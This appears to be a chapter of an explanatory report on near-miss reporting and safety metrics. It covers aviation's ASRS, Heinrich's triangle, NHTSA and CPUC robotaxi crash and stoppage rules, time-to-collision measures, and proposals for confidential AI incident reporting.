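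If a review lists 19 findings, as the Tempe report does, a company can agree with all of them and act on none. The NTSB reduces this risk by addressing each recommendation to a named organisation that has the power to carry it out. The conditions that somebody can change before the next crash matter more for prevention than the ones listed first. Nobody can make every operator attentive for hours at a time, but a company can put a second person in the car, watch recordings of operators and leave automatic emergency braking switched on.

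## Learning from near misses

The conditions that cause a crash often cause near misses first, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. In October 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

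In a more encouraging example, Waymo corrected its software and issued a recall after its robotaxis illegally passed school buses, in incidents where no child was hurt. Engineers could investigate each illegal pass individually as a warning. Companies and regulators also want to count near misses to see whether a service is getting safer, which is harder to do well.

### What a larger count adds

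If events happen independently and at random, a count of k events typically varies by about √k. The relative error of the rate is therefore:

√k ÷ k = 1/√k

The error is about 50% with 4 crashes and about 5% with 400 near misses. The company would have to drive 100 times as far to get the same precision from crashes alone.

The formula overstates precision if events share a cause. Suppose a company records 400 long stops in a year, all during four power cuts. Its estimate of how often such stops occur is nearly as uncertain as an estimate from four events, because one more power cut would add about 100 stops.

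A precise rate of near misses is also not yet a precise rate of crashes. To get from one to the other, engineers need to know what share of dangerous events end in a crash:

crash rate = rate of dangerous events × share that end in a crash

If they estimate this share from the same 4 crashes, the error is still about 50% and they have gained nothing. They need an estimate from a larger source, such as years of earlier driving, and the share must stay the same. Here is an invented case in which a software update changes it:

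| Software | Dangerous events | Share that end in a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| New | 200 | 3% | 6 |

The update raised the number of crashes by 50%, but a manager who tracked only the dangerous events would think it had halved the risk.

### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim about this ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 similar accidents with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

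The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out in 2011 that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are not available. He also argued that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is an example. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. That rate counts injuries such as those from slips and falls, and it is a poor measure of the risk that a tower will overflow with flammable liquid.

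The triangle still has some use. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more minor incidents were more likely to have a fatal one later. Their result supports using minor incidents to decide which sites to inspect first, but not a fixed ratio that applies everywhere.

Waymo's crash record suggests that the ratio of injury crashes to serious crashes differs even between human drivers and robotaxis on the same streets. In Waymo's human baseline, there are about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars have had about 180 injury crashes, so at the human ratio about 10 would have been serious. About 3 were, and chance alone would produce so few only about 1% of the time. A ratio measured on human drivers is therefore unreliable for predicting serious robotaxi crashes from minor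 ones.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the TWA crash, the FAA invited pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over as a neutral recipient and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends a report to NASA.
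2. At least two analysts with aviation experience read it. If it describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it on with the name attached.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.
4. An analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who keeps it as proof.
5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and describes some of them in a monthly newsletter.

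The reporter gets limited immunity in return. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the event within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violations in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, and in recent years around 100,000 a year. These counts depend partly on how many people choose to report, so they don't measure how often incidents happen. Suppose pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in one year and report 10% of the cases, or 100. If they stray 800 times the next year but report 20%, the number of reports rises to 160 even though there were fewer incidents. The immunity can also distort the counts, since pilots have more reason to report a mistake that a controller probably saw on radar.

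It is hard to know how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. ASRS is valuable mainly for the details in its reports. A single report of a confusing chart is enough for someone to correct it, even if many other pilots noticed the problem and didn't report it.

### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

The main federal data on automated cars cover crashes, not near misses. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report crashes in which automation was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), these are the current rules for cars with an automated driving system:

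| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or there was a strike of a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user |
| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

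The $1,000 threshold dates from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. If another driver now bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes $500 of damage, the company usually does not have to report it. A fall in reports after that date is therefore weak evidence that the cars became safer. Unlike Waymo's published crash rate, the order also covers crashes that a robotaxi allegedly contributed to without touching anything.

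NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists reasons not to compare companies by their crash totals. The data don't include mileage, a gap IIHS criticised, and a company whose cars automatically transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for a customer to complain. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the written account of what happened. Without that account, it is hard to learn much from a crash.

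Some organisations asked NHTSA to collect more data, but in May 2026 it decided to leave the order unchanged. NHTSA considers the order an early-warning system for defects, not a way to rank companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work.

Reporting near misses could add considerable work. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and estimates that each takes two hours. If there were ten near misses for every crash, reporting them in the same way would take 108,500 hours a year, more than five times the 19,208 hours NHTSA expects for the whole programme, including driver-assistance systems. Instead of a full report on every near miss, companies could send monthly totals that software calculates from the cars' records, with details of only the most dangerous events.

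Without such a requirement, the public learns about near misses mostly from witnesses and journalists. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's cars and pedestrians and cyclists. Such cases can reveal a hazard, but not how often it occurs.

### Disengagements and stops in California

For years, the most quoted figure on self-driving cars was miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement happens when a test car's automation fails or safety requires the driver to take over. Companies testing in California have reported disengagements to the DMV every year, and each had considerable freedom to decide which takeovers counted.

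The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019, ahead of Waymo's 13,219. But Baidu's 2019 figure came from only six disengagements, so its relative error was about 1/√6, or 41%, even if both companies counted the same way. The two companies also drove different routes. Worse, a company could improve its figure by discouraging safety drivers from taking over. In 2025, the DMV proposed new rules that would replace these reports with data on system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking.

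The CPUC chose to count stops instead. Its decision of November 2024 defined a stoppage event with three questions:

1. Did the car come to a complete stop?
2. Was it unable to proceed without outside help?
3. Did the stop last longer than the threshold?

A stop counts toward the fleet-wide totals after 30 seconds and requires its own report after two minutes. That report must include the time and exact location, and whether the car was blocking a traffic lane, a crosswalk, a bus stop, a fire station or the path of an emergency vehicle. These details make it possible to tell a nuisance from a hazard.

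Waymo, Cruise and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had wanted to report only stops that required staff to retrieve the car. San Francisco had suggested that even a record of every request for remote assistance could be useful. The CPUC's definition is a compromise, but it oddly counts time from when the car first stops, even if that stop is routine. A car that waits 90 seconds at a red light and then 30 seconds for an agent's answer is therefore counted as stationary for two minutes. This gives some support to Waymo's complaint that the total includes harmless stops.

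### Hard braking and time to collision

Engineers can also measure how close a car came to a crash. For a car that is catching up with the one in front, the time to collision is:

TTC = distance between the cars ÷ difference in their speeds

If a robotaxi travels at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a van travelling at 10, the time to collision (TTC) is 20 ÷ (15 − 10) = 4 seconds. At a distance of 5 metres, it is 1 second. Engineers might count every event in which the TTC falls below 1.5 seconds.

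Time to collision (TTC) misses some obvious dangers. Two cars travelling 2 metres apart at the same speed have an infinite TTC, even though they would crash if the front car braked hard. For paths that cross, engineers can instead measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If Elaine Herzberg had been half a second further across the road in Tempe, a measure like this would have flagged one of the most dangerous events of Uber's test programme.

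Hard braking is easy to record but hard to interpret. A car may brake hard because it noticed a child late, because another driver cut in, or because it mistook a plastic bag for an obstacle. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking would have reduced the number of hard-braking events, but it left the car less time to slow down before it hit Herzberg.

In *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010), Feng Guo and colleagues tested whether near-crashes are a good substitute for crashes. They used data from a study that had fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors for about a year. Software flagged suspicious movements, and people watched the videos to decide what had happened. They identified 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, so the relative errors of these counts were about 12% and 4%.

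Conditions with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. Counting near-crashes along with crashes made estimates of risk factors more precise, but generally too low. For example, if looking away from the road really tripled the risk of a crash, the combined data might show it only doubling the risk. The study supports using near-crashes to find out what makes human driving dangerous. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for robotaxis, which may get into and out of trouble in different ways than human drivers do.

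### The dispute over Waymo's stops

After the San Francisco blackout, the city wanted to know where Waymo's cars had stopped and for how long. The CPUC had required companies to collect this information but had left open whether they could keep it confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that, at a public conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.

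Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released its totals, including the 1,593 stops, but said it was not waiving its claim to confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. In February, SFMTA asked the commission to reject such claims for stops on public roads. The city wanted the number, duration and location of the stops so it could check companies' emergency plans and see, for example, whether a depot was too close to a critical city facility.

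The city's records are a poor substitute. They list 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came from calls to the city's non-emergency number. The sevenfold increase is good evidence that something went wrong, but the total is less than 3% of the stops that Waymo logged. Neither total shows how much the cars obstructed the streets, because Waymo's includes harmless stops and the city's leaves out many that caused trouble.

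Waymo has an argument for some secrecy, because a competitor with a map of every stop could work out which junctions confuse its software. Exact times and locations might also reveal where a passenger was going. The CPUC accepted a similar concern when it made disclosure the default for ride-hailing companies such as Uber. According to the University of San Diego's *The CPUC Adopts Final Decision Mandating Transparency for Transportation Companies*, the decision keeps exact coordinates confidential but no longer lets companies file blanket requests for secrecy.

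Waymo could meet these concerns without withholding everything. It could give the fire department exact records, without passengers' details, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish stoppage durations by neighbourhood. The CPUC has been slow to settle the matter. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision of 4 September, covered airports, permits and new types of vehicle but not the confidentiality of stoppage data.

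### Near misses on a social media platform

Harm on a platform often has no single moment at which it almost happened, so it is more practical to look for accounts that enter a hazardous state and leave it again. These three measures are illustrations, not existing standards:

- **Lost protection:** of all the days on which users under 18 were active, the share on which their accounts had adult settings. The platform could estimate this from accounts whose age it later corrected.
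- **Repeated themes:** the share of teenagers' accounts in which more than 30 of any 100 consecutive videos are about sadness, self-harm or dieting.
- **Late interception:** the number of messages from adult strangers that reach a teenager's inbox before the platform removes them unread.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 teenagers' accounts exceed the limit on repeated themes in one week, and 240 of them fall below it again within three days. Engineers should track both the 300 accounts that enter the hazardous state and the 60 that stay in it for more than three days. A change to the feed might reduce how many accounts enter that state without reducing how many stay in it, and the users who stay are probably the ones most at risk.

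These events are less clearly near misses than a car stopping just short of a pedestrian. Some of the 240 teenagers may already have come to harm without anyone noticing, while others may have been researching a school project. The measures also depend on how well the platform recognises themes and estimates ages, so a classifier that misses sad videos will make the feed look safer. To check whether a measure predicts harm, researchers would need to compare it with surveys or health data, or with an experiment such as TikTok's control group.

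### AI incident databases and confidential reporting

Several organisations collect reports of failures in many kinds of AI system. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, accepts reports of harm and near harm and links them to news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for incidents.

Someone designing an age check can use these databases to look up how earlier age checks failed. The databases are much less useful for measuring trends, because the number of entries depends on how many journalists write about AI and what interests them. They also contain few near misses, since a failure that harmed nobody is rarely news. Articles seldom give the software version or explain which components interacted, and an engineer would need both to prevent a repeat.

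People inside the companies know these details, so some researchers want a confidential reporting system for AI. Kris Shrishak proposed one modelled on aviation in *How to deal with an AI near-miss: Look to the skies* (2023). *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) focused on outside researchers who find flaws in general-purpose models. It recommended a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw.

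ASRS would be hard to copy exactly. Reporting can protect pilots from having the FAA suspend their licences. Software engineers have no licence to lose, but they may fear being fired or sued for revealing secrets, so a law would have to protect them from their employers. Removing names from reports may also fail to hide the source. There are thousands of airline crews, but a report about a remote-assistance desk with 70 agents and 3,000 driverless cars could only come from Waymo.

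Mandatory reporting avoids some of these problems but usually applies only after harm has occurred. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. If a high-risk system nearly kills someone but causes no such harm, its provider does not have to report the event under that definition.

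### Silence, gaming and too many alarms

People report less when reports count against them. If a robotaxi company paid bonuses to depots with few near misses, some managers would improve safety and others would stop recording near misses, and the totals would look the same. The company could tell these depots apart by comparing the reports with records that managers cannot influence. If a car's sensors show 50 cases of hard braking near pedestrians and staff reported two, staff are underreporting and the car's driving also needs fixing.

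Targets for automatic measures can also go wrong, as Uber's braking delay shows. Tracking two measures together helps if it is hard to improve both by cheating. A company that delays braking will have fewer hard stops but more events with a short time to collision. A platform that relabels sad videos may appear to reduce repeated themes, but teenagers' survey answers will probably not improve.

Collecting everything creates a different problem, because most of the flagged cases can be false alarms. Suppose a fleet brakes sharply 100,000 times a day and 20 of those are real near misses. Software that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will find 19 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If a person needs five minutes to check each, the company has to pay for about 85 hours of review every day, and less than 2% of the cases reviewed will be real near misses. Reviewers may then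 stop looking closely.

Accurate warnings help only if someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined records from roughly the previous three years and found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data existed before the collision, but the FAA had not changed the helicopter route.

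Uber also had warnings before the Tempe crash. Five days earlier, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives that the company's test cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Macrae cites reports that Uber did not always act quickly on safety concerns.

A company can decide in advance which events require a response and who must respond. A single illegal pass of a school bus could trigger an investigation within a day, because the next one might kill a child. For hard braking, it may be enough to check a random sample each week and investigate if the share of real near misses rises.
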